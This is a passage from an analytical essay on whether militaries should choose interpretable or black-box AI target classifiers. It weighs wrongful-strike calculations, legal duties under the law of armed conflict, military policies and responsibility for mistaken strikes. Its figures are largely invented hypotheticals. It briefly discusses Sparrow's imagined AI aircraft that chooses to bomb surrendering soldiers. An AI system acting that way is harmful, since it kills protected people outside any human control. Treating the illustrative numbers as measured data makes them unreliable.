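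The harm calculation supports this argument when review is equally good for both classifiers. Choosing the interpretable model then results in 7.2 additional wrongful strikes in the small-gap case and 57.6 in the large-gap case. In this calculation, the assurance that London's exception requires would be evidence that reviewers can reach the catch rate the interpretable model needs. The argument is very hard to rebut for an unsupervised weapon with a large accuracy gap, provided that someone has measured the gap in the conditions where the weapon will be used.

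London himself sets that condition. He would restrict each medical system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, and he wants those tests to cover the variety of real hospitals. He also wants trials that compare patient outcomes under the system with those under existing practice before doctors adopt it. A ministry that cited London in support of a black box with a near-perfect score on a standard radar test would be ignoring this part of his argument.

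Militaries would find such trials difficult because they may never learn who was in a burnt-out truck, whereas doctors can usually find out later whether a patient had the disease. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't say whether their AI tools are making things better or worse if they don't assess the effects of the operations those tools support. Without such assessments, the ministry would know the classifiers' test scores but not their false positive rates in war.

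London also limits the argument to fields in which people understand little about the underlying causes. Doctors who don't know why a drug works can't easily judge a model's reasons for recommending it. But anyone can tell that soil colour has no bearing on whether a vehicle is a tank, so a person who reads a vehicle classifier's reasons is more likely to spot a bad one. This advantage mostly disappears with radar images, which few people can read.

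One of London's medical examples applies to both kinds of classifier. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Critics took this as a reason to use models people can read. London replied that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and would be wrong only if doctors used it to decide who needed that care. Target classifiers could have the same problem if developers train them on sites that analysts listed as targets. They would learn to predict what analysts list, including the analysts' mistakes, and would score highly for repeating them.

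### Why accuracy may not improve decisions

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, replies to London and others that even if only outcomes matter, a more accurate system does not guarantee better ones, because people decide what to do with its output. They may accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones. Klaudia Klonowska and Taylor Kate Woodcock, researchers at the Asser Institute in The Hague, make a similar point about targeting in Stories of Purpose The Hague's *AI in the battlefield*. They warn that even a system that performs well can have unintended consequences because of the way people interact with it.

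Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent of the time with an AI system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. In targeting, reviewers who behaved this way would lose much of the benefit of a more accurate classifier and reject many of its correct reports of real targets.

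People can also become careless. In another of the studies, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system made worse decisions, and put in less time and effort, than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. The same could happen with a target classifier. Suppose the classifier wrongly reports 3 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, and reviewers stop half of these false positives. If an upgrade cuts the rate to 2 per cent but the reviewers relax and stop only 20 per cent, wrongful strikes rise from 13.5 to 14.4.

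This is a good argument against buying a classifier on accuracy alone, but a weaker one for interpretable models. The recruiters' systems differed in accuracy, not interpretability, and an accurate interpretable model might make reviewers just as careless. Buijsman admits that common explanations, such as feature-importance scores, have improved people's decisions little or not at all. He thinks this is because they did not help people understand the system. He may be right, but then the benefit of real understanding is still largely untested.

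In the most encouraging study he cites, which used reasoning puzzles, some people saw only a chatbot's answers, while others also saw explanations and relied on the chatbot less. When its answers became less accurate, the people who saw only answers relied on it as much as before. Similarly, when a weapon moves into new terrain, reviewers may keep the habits they formed when the classifier was usually right. However, a chatbot's explanation helps people check an answer but doesn't necessarily show how the chatbot reached it, so the study does not show that the model itself has to be interpretable.

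Buijsman also argues that outcomes depend on how well people can correct a system over time. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the colour and shape made the cause easy to guess. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose in an opaque system. In the bus example, the interpretable model overtook the black box only because engineers could correct one rule instead of retraining a network.

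Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can understand. He and London apply the same test here and disagree mainly about what to presume when evidence is missing. The size of the accuracy gap is a reasonable guide to which presumption to adopt. If the interpretable model reports five times as many civilian vehicles, its supporters should have to prove that review makes up the difference. If it reports only 50% more, neither presumption is safe, and the ministry should test both classifiers with real reviewers in unfamiliar terrain before choosing.

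### A black box that can only stop a strike

Buijsman's own solution is to use opaque systems differently. He describes a health insurer whose AI automatically pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Because employees make every rejection, nobody has to explain one by reference to the AI. He also describes a breast cancer screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and either could refer the patient for more tests.

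A weapons designer could adapt this idea by letting a black box block strikes but never propose them. The interpretable model would report possible targets, and an alert would reach the reviewer only if the black box also classified the vehicle as a target. In the small-gap case, the number of false positives reaching the reviewer would depend on how much the two classifiers' errors overlapped. If the errors were independent, the reviewer would see an average of 0.54 false positives from the 900 civilian vehicles. If all 18 of the black box's false positives were also among the interpretable model's 27, the reviewer would see 18.

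With a catch rate of 20 per cent, this arrangement would never cause more than the black box's 14.4 wrongful strikes and could cause far fewer. It would find between 90 and 95 of the lawful targets, missing up to five more than the black box. The two classifiers would probably share many errors, because classifiers trained on the same images tend to learn the same shortcuts. Reviewers might also become less careful if they knew that both systems had agreed. Even so, a ministry that can afford to run both classifiers should test them together before it gives up either accuracy or interpretability.

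### The Minab school

The choice of classifier does not affect mistakes that start elsewhere. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while a letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) cites reports of 175 dead. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the available account rests mainly on what officials and other sources have told reporters.

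Most of that account concerns old intelligence. According to Just Security, a preliminary military inquiry attributed the strike to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Senator Kaine's (2026) letter to the US defence secretary cites reports that an analyst questioned the site's classification as early as 2019, but that the military kept revalidating it as a target. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war.

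Accounts differ on AI's role. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes. But officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was probably not to blame, and sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who compile and check target lists. The site was a fixed target that the military had selected in advance, so the strike did not depend on a classifier recognising an unknown object. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare old and new images had little reason to doubt the listing.

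On this evidence, replacing a black box with an interpretable classifier, or the reverse, might have changed nothing. Greater readability would not obviously have helped either, since the commanders already had a plain warning that their information was old. Albergotti notes that image-comparison software could have looked for changes at the site, though it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. Software that checked every listed site for changes might have prevented the strike even if nobody could follow its computation, provided commanders could not bypass its warnings as well. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

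## What the law of armed conflict and military policy require

A ministry that knows which classifier would cause less civilian harm must still check whether it may lawfully use that classifier. Kwik and Van Engers found no explicit prohibition on opaque AI in the law of armed conflict, and in 2021 they thought a new treaty was unlikely soon because so many states would have to agree. The law's general rules still apply, and many bind every state as customary law, whichever treaties it has joined. Lawyers have to work out whether each rule requires performance, explainability or both. They too usually use "explainability" to cover both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations.

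### Weapons that cannot distinguish

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains, these include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one. Kwik and Van Engers give the example of the M-87 Orkan rocket, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded as indiscriminate in 2007 because it could not be directed at specific targets in Zagreb.

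This rule is mainly about performance. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that explaining a weapon's outputs does not improve its ability to tell civilians from combatants, though it can show people the limits of that ability. The law does not require perfection. Kwik and Van Engers note that no weapon has ever been accurate all the time, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful.

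How accurate a classifier has to be depends on where a military uses it. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers in Brussels, Kwik (2026) tests the claim that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from military targets by asking what happens if the military uses it in a desert. Where there are no civilians, even a poor classifier cannot mistake one for a target. According to Salmanowitz, many experts, including some at the US Department of Defense, therefore hold that an autonomous weapon is not unlawful in itself if some of its uses are lawful.

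The limits are still in dispute. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2023) writes that lawyers first need to clarify what "specific military objective" means for weapons that run on preprogrammed instructions. A target profile describes a type of object, and it is unclear how precisely it must identify particular objects.

Explainability matters here because people need to predict what the weapon will do. Kwik and Van Engers, drawing on earlier legal writing, argue that a weapon is not adequately controllable, and therefore unlawful, if there is more than a remote chance that it will behave unforeseeably. Applied strictly, this test could rule out almost every image classifier, including interpretable ones, since one interpretable model, a prototype network, has responded to image compression that people could barely see. A more workable test is whether people know the conditions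 in which the weapon becomes unreliable. They can learn these conditions by reading the model or testing it.

### The weapon review

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this as one of the few rules of the law of armed conflict that also apply in peacetime. The rule covers the study and development of a weapon as well as its purchase, so a state should not wait until the weapon is finished to review it. Experts disagree about whether states outside the Protocol, such as the United States, must hold formal reviews. Kwik and Van Engers argue that an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful whether or not anyone has reviewed it.

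Their main argument for interpretability concerns this stage. Before adopting a weapon, a state needs to know that the weapon can make the required distinctions reliably enough. Developers can test an opaque model to estimate its reliability, but battlefield data may differ greatly from the training data, and nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. If developers can interpret the model, they can check whether it has learned the task properly, correct some weaknesses, and warn reviewers about the rest. Reviewers can then approve the weapon with conditions, such as a ban on its use in certain terrain.

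Kwik and Van Engers therefore want states to build in interpretability from the start rather than after an incident. They would accept either an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations, provided the explanations are accurate as well as persuasive. If Rudin is right, post-hoc explanations often fail to meet that condition.

Reviewers can sometimes set conditions without an interpretable model. Shaya found by testing that a radar network became unreliable at unfamiliar angles, and a reviewer could turn that result into a restriction without reading the network. Reading a model helps most with rare cases that a test would miss. Suppose one in 1,000 civilian vehicles is a type of bus that the classifier always mistakes for a troop carrier. A test on 3,000 civilian vehicles would include three such buses on average, and about one test in 20 would include none. If the classifier also made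 60 other mistakes, reviewers probably would not notice three more. With a short rule list, they could check the dimensions of every local bus against the rules before testing began. They could not do this with a deep network or with a prototype network that relies on one.

Article 36 thus calls for evidence of performance, and for explainability where testing leaves gaps. Neither reading a model nor testing it will reveal every fault. The Asser Institute's *‘Iterative assessment’* describes a later proposal by Kwik for militaries to repeat their reviews and learn systematically from failures in use. Militaries could then make a second failure less likely, even if nobody could have foreseen the first. This would work for both interpretable and black-box models, although engineers can correct a readable rule more easily.

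### Cases of doubt

Article 50 establishes a presumption that people are civilians in case of doubt. Article 52 establishes a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. Neither article specifies how probable it must be that a person or object is a lawful target before the presumption no longer applies.

How much doubt a classifier's score implies depends on the base rate, meaning how common lawful targets are among the vehicles it scores. Suppose that half the vehicles in a supplier's test were lawful targets, and that 83 of every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.83 were targets. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a target, the odds that a vehicle with the same score is a target fall from 83:17 to (83 × 1):(17 × 99), or about 1 to 20. The vehicle is about 95 per cent likely to be civilian, even though the classifier recognises each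 type of vehicle as well as before. To apply the presumption, an operator needs reliable scores, adjusted for the local traffic. This requires good performance and documentation, but doesn't require anyone to follow the classifier's computation.

Commanders have more need to know the reasons for software's output when it judges what people are doing. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, discusses civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. A US naval handbook suggests that international law does not define direct participation, so combatants have to decide honestly whether a civilian is taking part, using all the relevant facts available. Sullivan argues that commanders can hardly do this without knowing the basis for the software's output. His argument is strong for software that labels behaviour as hostile but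 weaker for software that tells tanks from trucks, because a commander can often check the vehicle with another camera without knowing the classifier's reasons.

### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 requires attackers to verify their targets and to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental civilian harm. A false positive is mainly a failure of verification, while the duty to choose suitable weapons mainly protects bystanders. Together, the two duties favour whichever available classifier is likely to cause less civilian harm.

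The interpretable model may be the better choice under Article 57, even with a lower test score, if reviewers catch enough of its false positives. The duty is also limited to what is "feasible". Commanders have to choose well among the weapons they have, but the article does not oblige a state to buy the best classifier on the market.

Sullivan thinks explainability is essential because commanders cannot easily verify a target without knowing what information the software used to identify it and how it weighted each item. Kwik and Van Engers ask for less at this stage. They agree that the rules depend on what an attacker can foresee, since proportionality concerns the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause". Commanders therefore have to consider how the weapon will react to the number of civilians nearby or to likely enemy countermeasures. But few commanders could audit an algorithm,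 and none could reasonably do so with lives at stake. Commanders instead need a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that place, which engineers and reviewers can give them as a few concrete rules about when not to use it. Kwik and Van Engers cite the Patriot, whose operators never learned of its weaknesses, as an example of what happens without that understanding.

The duty of precaution calls for a weapon that performs well and predictably, while most interpretation of the model happens earlier. Wood goes further and holds that predictability may be enough for simple autonomous weapons to be used lawfully.

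Salmanowitz suggests using explanations more directly, by allowing a weapon to engage a target only if its own explanation meets certain criteria. This check would amount to one more rule in an interpretable model, but in a black box it would depend on a post-hoc explanation, and a wrong explanation could permit the strike.

### How far the argument against opacity goes

Kwik and Van Engers conclude from these difficulties that fully opaque AI, which offers no interpretability, is inconsistent with states' obligations under the law of armed conflict. They are more cautious in their closing remarks, writing that "an argument could be made" for this conclusion. They add that pursuing performance alone and giving up all interpretability would not conform to the law.

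It is easier to defend the cautious claim that opacity makes the legal duties harder to fulfil, though a state might still fulfil them through long and realistic tests. Few classifiers may be fully opaque, since engineers can learn something about what a deep network uses by masking parts of its input. Unless someone specifies how much opacity is too much, a supplier can claim that almost any black box is lawful.

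### A minimum for both, then performance

In *Performance or Explainability* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers treat both qualities as legal requirements that conflict in practice, because improving one may reduce the other. They argue that the law sets a minimum for each, and that a state should put performance first once a system meets both. According to the Asser Institute (2024), they base this on principles such as the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise the risk to civilians. A weapon that performs worse makes more errors, while a less explainable one makes it harder to hold its users accountable afterwards.

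The table applies the rule to four invented classifiers that all find the same share of lawful targets. It measures explainability by how often trained reviewers correctly predict each classifier's output for a new vehicle.

| Classifier | Civilian vehicles wrongly reported | Outputs that reviewers predict correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list | 6% | 98% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 2.8% | 90% |
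| Prototype network | 2.5% | 82% |
| Black box with heat maps | 1.5% | 65% |

Suppose a ministry lets a classifier wrongly report at most 3 per cent of civilian vehicles and requires that reviewers can predict at least 80 per cent of its outputs. The rule list fails on performance and the black box fails on explainability. The ministry should choose the prototype network, although people understand the concept bottleneck model better. If the ministry lowered the explainability minimum to 60 per cent, it would have to choose the black box. If it instead kept that minimum and tightened the limit on false positives to 2 per cent, no classifier would qualify, and the ministry would have to develop a better one or use none.

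The choice therefore depends almost entirely on where the minimums are set. The rule also doesn't settle which classifier to use when two perform equally well, as often happens with tables of measurements. Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes in such cases would settle it.

### Who sets the minimums, and in what units

No treaty gives a figure for either minimum. In 2021 Kwik and Van Engers urged the international community to consider what quantitative standard of reliability would be acceptable for opaque AI. Without an agreed standard, each state sets its own, and the ministry that sets it may also be the one seeking to acquire the weapon.

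Kwik's presentation also describes developers who struggle to translate legal principles into specifications because they lack legal expertise, and reviews that overlook important factors as a result. To help them, Kwik has prepared a toolkit, due for open release at the end of 2026, that links legal norms to factors such as the environment, the targets and the users' awareness. It explains how to evaluate each factor and which ones trade off against each other or become dangerous in combination. The toolkit should help a ministry write down a numerical minimum, but someone will still have to decide how high to set it.

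A performance minimum could be a false positive rate, but only for a stated sensor, terrain and type of traffic, because the same radar network may pass where its developers trained it and fail in the next town. Results also depend on whether the ministry tests the classifier alone or together with its reviewers. If it tests them together, any explanation that helps reviewers catch errors counts as performance, so putting performance first could favour the interpretable model.

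There is no agreed way to measure explainability. One option is to test how well people can predict a system's outputs, as in the table, which fits the legal concern with foreseeability. But in the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could predict the formula's output well were no better at correcting its mistakes, so a high score would not show that people can catch errors. People might also learn to predict a black box through long experience, as Wood's dog handler learns to predict the dog.

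An explainability minimum adds little to thorough testing if the tests cover the conditions of use so well that reviewers can predict the weapon's behaviour from the results. It adds more if data are scarce, as with a new enemy vehicle, or if a dangerous case is too rare to appear in a test. Even then, it helps only if people can follow the part of the model that causes the error. A classifier could meet the minimum with an explanation that convincingly highlights turrets and tracks, even though its first stage relied on the ground around the vehicle, and the ministry would then have accepted lower accuracy in return for false assurance.

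A better minimum standard might test what people can do with the model. For instance, the ministry could plant a fault in a copy of the classifier and require engineers to find it within a fixed time. If engineers using masking tests and heat maps found the fault in a black box as often as they found it in an interpretable model, the ministry would have little reason to insist on an interpretable design.

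### Writers who want more explainability, or less

Sullivan would give explainability more weight than a performance-first rule does. He argues that law relies on reasons, since police have to justify an arrest and the legality of an attack often depends on whether the explanation for it is sound. If commanders cannot interpret a system's output, they cannot assess it by standards that states wrote for human judgement. He considers this problem especially serious for proportionality. Germany, for example, has stated that "no abstract calculations" are possible in assessing military advantage, so commanders should not accept a figure for it from a system they cannot question.

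The argument is most persuasive for software that weighs civilian harm against military advantage, which a target classifier does not do. Sullivan accepts that AI may identify targets more accurately than people and considers this its most promising use. Sullivan also predicts that rushing to adopt systems nobody understands will lead to catastrophe, but does not compare wrongful strikes with and without explainable software.

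An article in the law journal *JUSTICE* also calls for military AI to provide explanations that people can understand, partly to meet legal obligations. However, it calls for explainability only "when possible". A requirement that lapses whenever the preferred model cannot meet it is not a minimum in Kwik and Van Engers's sense.

Others, such as Wood, warn against overrating explainability. One could go further and require none for some weapons. If a ship's defences fire only at incoming missiles over open sea, and have a long record of realistic tests, a black box might satisfy all the duties above. This exception is reasonable where the setting is simple and civilians are absent. It is much harder to defend for a loitering munition over a town, where no test could include every kind of vehicle and every way it might appear.

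### Military policy in December 2026

Like Kwik and Van Engers's rule, the US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoDD 3000.09, requires both performance and explainability but sets no figure for either. The 2023 version requires a weapon to have shown appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. It also refers to technologies and data sources that are "explainable" by relevant personnel, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its central standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Just Security reports that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that US diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level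 varies with the setting.

That wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to update the directive by early September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and does not mention explainability. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". A radar network that fails in new terrain would not meet that definition, however well it did in the standard test. Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it if necessary, which they can often do without following its computation. If the new directive adopts only these four terms, the US requirement will shift towards performance.

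NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "Explainability and Traceability" among its principles, under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent. The word "appropriately" lets each member decide how much explainability a given system needs, and perhaps that it needs none. Sullivan notes that the revised strategy of 2024 reaffirmed the principles but set no goals for explainability.

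British policy, published in 2022, includes "understanding" among its five principles for military AI. What a person must understand depends on their role. The policy allows for some machine-learning systems being hard to explain fully, but the people responsible should be able to audit either the system or its outputs. A black box could therefore meet the principle if its outputs could be audited.

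The ICRC takes a stricter view, and in 2021 it recommended a new rule against autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a rule would legally require some degree of explainability. But it would apply to the weapon's effects, not the computation inside it, so a state could argue that extensive testing had made a black box's effects predictable enough.

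International agreements add little on explainability. Sullivan observes that the political declaration on military AI, which the United States and other countries adopted in November 2023, does not mention explainability or interpretability. It commits them only to transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, states agreed in 2019 on 11 guiding principles, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies and that humans remain responsible, but do not require explainability. States were still discussing draft text in 2025, and Just Security reported in July 2026 that they had not reached the UN's goal of a binding treaty, partly because they disagreed about how to define the weapons.

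None of these policies favors an interpretable model over a black box with a post-hoc explanation. A supplier could therefore try to satisfy the US wording by adding heat maps to a deep network, even if the maps did not show how the network used the evidence. A ministry that wants more has to write that into the contract, for example by requiring the supplier to show that each explanation matches what the classifier computed.

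## Responsibility for a wrongful strike

Whichever classifier a ministry buys, some strikes will kill civilians by mistake. Supporters of interpretable models often argue that these models make it easier to hold someone responsible afterwards. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), people must be able to trace a harmful system's reasoning to "diagnose the issue and assign responsibility". If so, a ministry might have a reason to accept lower accuracy even if interpretability does not reduce deaths.

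### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. The owner is to blame if a candle burns down a house, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it.

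Interpretability would narrow this gap. Matthias writes that engineers can inspect and correct a program made of written rules at any time, but cannot see what a neural network has learned or failed to learn. But much of the argument concerns machines that keep learning in use. A military can freeze a classifier before testing it, so that it uses the same version it tested. A frozen black box is still opaque, but its developers have more control over it than the manufacturer has over the lift.

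Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his view, the aircraft makes its own choices, so neither the programmers nor the commander controlled it, and nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. He concludes that it would be unethical to use such weapons.

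A target classifier is much simpler than the autonomous aircraft in Sparrow's example. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack accepts the risk that shells will land off target and is responsible for any deaths. Interpretability would not settle who is responsible for the aircraft's attack. The aircraft had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but knowing them would not give investigators anyone to blame, because the gap in responsibility comes from the machine's independence rather than its opacity.

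Philosophers still disagree about the responsibility gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "fatalists", who think nobody can close it, from "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), neither explainability nor human control is widely accepted as a solution.

### How opacity obstructs investigation and blame

Kwik and Van Engers examine what happens after the use of an opaque weapon violates the law of armed conflict. States must take measures to stop violations and prevent repeats, including investigating them and disciplining the people responsible. They must also put on trial those responsible for grave breaches, the most serious violations.

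If investigators cannot find the cause of a mistake, the military cannot fix that cause in other weapons with the same software, or warn commanders about an enemy tactic that triggers the mistake. Kwik and Van Engers say that users who cannot correct the cause should withdraw the weapon. A state whose weapon relies on a black box can therefore still meet its duty to prevent a repeat, but it may have to stop using the weapon.

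Blame is hard to assign because criminal law seldom punishes people for results they could not foresee. The International Criminal Court generally requires defendants to have known that a violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A less strict standard covers people who knew of a risk and accepted it, but Kwik and Van Engers think that even this standard would not cover a user who knew nothing about how the weapon worked. Users and designers of an opaque weapon could then escape blame through ignorance, which would give them a reason not to look for faults.

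Intent is also hard to prove. Kwik and Van Engers describe a US case against a trader named Coscia, whose algorithm manipulated a market by placing false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that Coscia had asked for this function, which a readable program could not have replaced. If he had only told a learning program to maximise profit, and it had arrived at the same method by itself, prosecutors would have struggled to show that he intended it.

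Causation raises a similar problem. If a gust of wind blows a missile into a block of flats, the law still treats the person who launched it as the cause, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque weapon, investigators may not know whether the mistake came from the user's settings, the surroundings or an enemy disguise. Kwik and Van Engers argue that if the weapon were interpretable, a court could more easily blame a user who knew, or should have known, that certain enemy behaviour could cause a fatal mistake.

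### What a readable rule leaves open

A readable model cannot show who should have known about a fault. Suppose a rule classifies any vehicle longer than nine metres with a hot rear engine as a troop carrier, and a bus matches it. Investigators can see which features caused the error. Whether the commander should have expected the error depends on whether the training covered the rule, whether anyone had reported that such buses used the road, and whether there was time to ask. To establish this, investigators need manuals, messages and witness statements, as they would for a black box.

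The Patriot's explicit criteria helped the Tornado inquiry find what had gone wrong, but they do not show how to divide the blame among the programmers, testers and operators. Earlier tests had reportedly revealed the danger, and their results are better evidence of who could have known about it. A military can run similar tests on a black box.

A readable model could also shift blame to the wrong person. An operator who had ten seconds to read a list of attributes is easier to accuse than one who saw only a label, even if the list did not help. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of liability in health care, warns that doctors may suspend their own judgement to limit their responsibility. Operators might likewise approve whatever the screen seems to support, or reject real targets to protect themselves.

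### Answering for a known error rate

A commander can foresee that a classifier will make mistakes without foreseeing any particular one. Suppose a black box misidentifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as targets, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, among 100 civilian vehicles, and almost 100 per cent among 900.

Matthias does not think such figures settle who is responsible. Even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, he argues, errors are still possible, so the figure is not a useful answer. This is a fair point about the particular error, but somebody chose to install the lift knowing the figure, and Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. People can be responsible for choosing a classifier in the same way.

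Simpson and Müller develop this reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, which depends on its value, its cost and who bears the risk. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If someone drives a seven-ton truck over a bridge with a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible.

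For weapons, public authorities would set and enforce the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in approved conditions. A commander who sent a classifier approved for open country into a town would be to blame for the resulting deaths, and nobody would have to understand how the model works to establish this.

Even if everyone did their duty, there might still be deaths for which nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller give the example of a permitted level of one non-combatant attacked for every 100 combatants. This gap in blame would also exist with an interpretable model. However, Simpson and Müller distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a malaria drug with a rare, known side effect may owe compensation to a patient who suffers it, even if the company was right to sell the drug. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic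 AI* (2026) similarly separates owing people reasons for one's conduct from deserving blame for it. An official could owe bereaved families an explanation of why the ministry chose a classifier, even if the choice was reasonable.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility for a weapon's actions in advance. This would work for both interpretable and black-box classifiers, and would guarantee that somebody is held responsible for a wrongful strike. But that person may still be unable to explain the mistake, and their promise would mean little without a penalty.

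People can be held responsible for an error rate only if they know it or should have measured it. Shaya found that a radar network can be far less accurate in new scenes, so officials who relied on its original test score in a new town would have to explain why they had not tested it there. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, write that users of an opaque weapon may not know which mistakes could occur, and so cannot restrict its use to avoid them. They argue that good judgement and minimal sufficient knowledge of the system can make up for much of this problem. Their argument is more plausible when a person reviews each target than when the weapon is out of radio contact.

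### One strike under two choices

In the small-gap case, the black-box classifier wrongly reports 2 per cent of civilian vehicles and the interpretable one 3 per cent. In this hypothetical, a munition destroys a bus and kills everyone aboard.

Suppose the ministry had chosen the black box. Investigators could replay the sensor recording with parts of the image hidden. They might find that hiding the luggage on the roof changes the label, but they could not be sure that the luggage was the whole cause. A court could learn whether the ministry tested the classifier on buses, whether the developer disclosed any failures, and whether the commander used the weapon in approved conditions. Prosecutors would find it hard to prove that anyone foresaw this particular mistake. If the state were willing to tell them, the families could learn that the software mistook the bus for a target, how often it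 makes such mistakes, and who chose it and why.

If the ministry had chosen the interpretable model, and it was a short rule list, investigators could quickly find the rule that matched the bus. A court would have a stronger case against anyone who knew both the rule and the local buses. The families could also learn which features led to the strike, although if the model's first stage was a deep network, the reason for a false measurement might still be unknown. But the families could ask whether the strike would still have happened with the black box. If the ministry kept a copy of it, investigators could find out by running the recording through it. The table shows what each person might have to answer for.

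| Who answers | If the black box caused the strike | If the interpretable model caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Whether they tested it on buses and disclosed its failures | Whether they noticed that the rule matched buses and warned the ministry |
| Procurement officials | Why they accepted a model whose mistakes were hard to foresee | Why they accepted 50 per cent more false positives |
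| Commanders | Whether they used it only in approved conditions | The same, and whether they knew that buses matching the rule used the road |
| The state | Compensation, and correcting or withdrawing the weapon | The same, and why its policy favoured the less accurate model |

The ministry may have chosen well even if the black box would have spared this bus. If all 18 of the black box's false positives are among the interpretable model's 27, switching to the black box would spare nine vehicles and endanger no new ones. If the errors are independent, switching would spare about 26 vehicles and endanger about 17 others, so victims of either classifier could often say that the other would have saved them. It is fairer to judge officials on the evidence they had when they chose.

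Simpson and Müller set two conditions for choosing a weapon system. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. A less accurate interpretable model could meet the first and still fail the second. The officials who chose it could defend themselves with trials in which reviewers caught enough of its extra errors, or with tests in which it did better in new terrain. Without such evidence, they would share the blame for the additional deaths, even if they chose the model to make mistakes easier to explain.

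### What the families are owed

Sparrow believes that grieving relatives are "entitled to an answer as to why they died", including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He considers this part of the respect owed even to enemies, so a low error rate would not remove the obligation. The political philosopher Kate Vredenburgh takes a similar view of civilian life, telling Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, that people are owed explanations when AI makes decisions that affect their lives. The institute notes that people refused a loan, a home or bail have no basis to object if nobody gives them a reason.

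The passengers killed on the bus can no longer object, but their relatives can dispute a claim that the bus was military, or demand compensation. An explanation might also protect other passengers if the bus company could change whatever caused the misclassification. A military would probably refuse to reveal the cause, because enemy soldiers could copy the change.

However, Sparrow is referring to a person's reasons. "The vehicle was more than nine metres long and hot at the rear" explains the classification, but not why anyone allowed software to select targets on a road that buses used. Officials can answer that question whether they chose an interpretable model or a black box.

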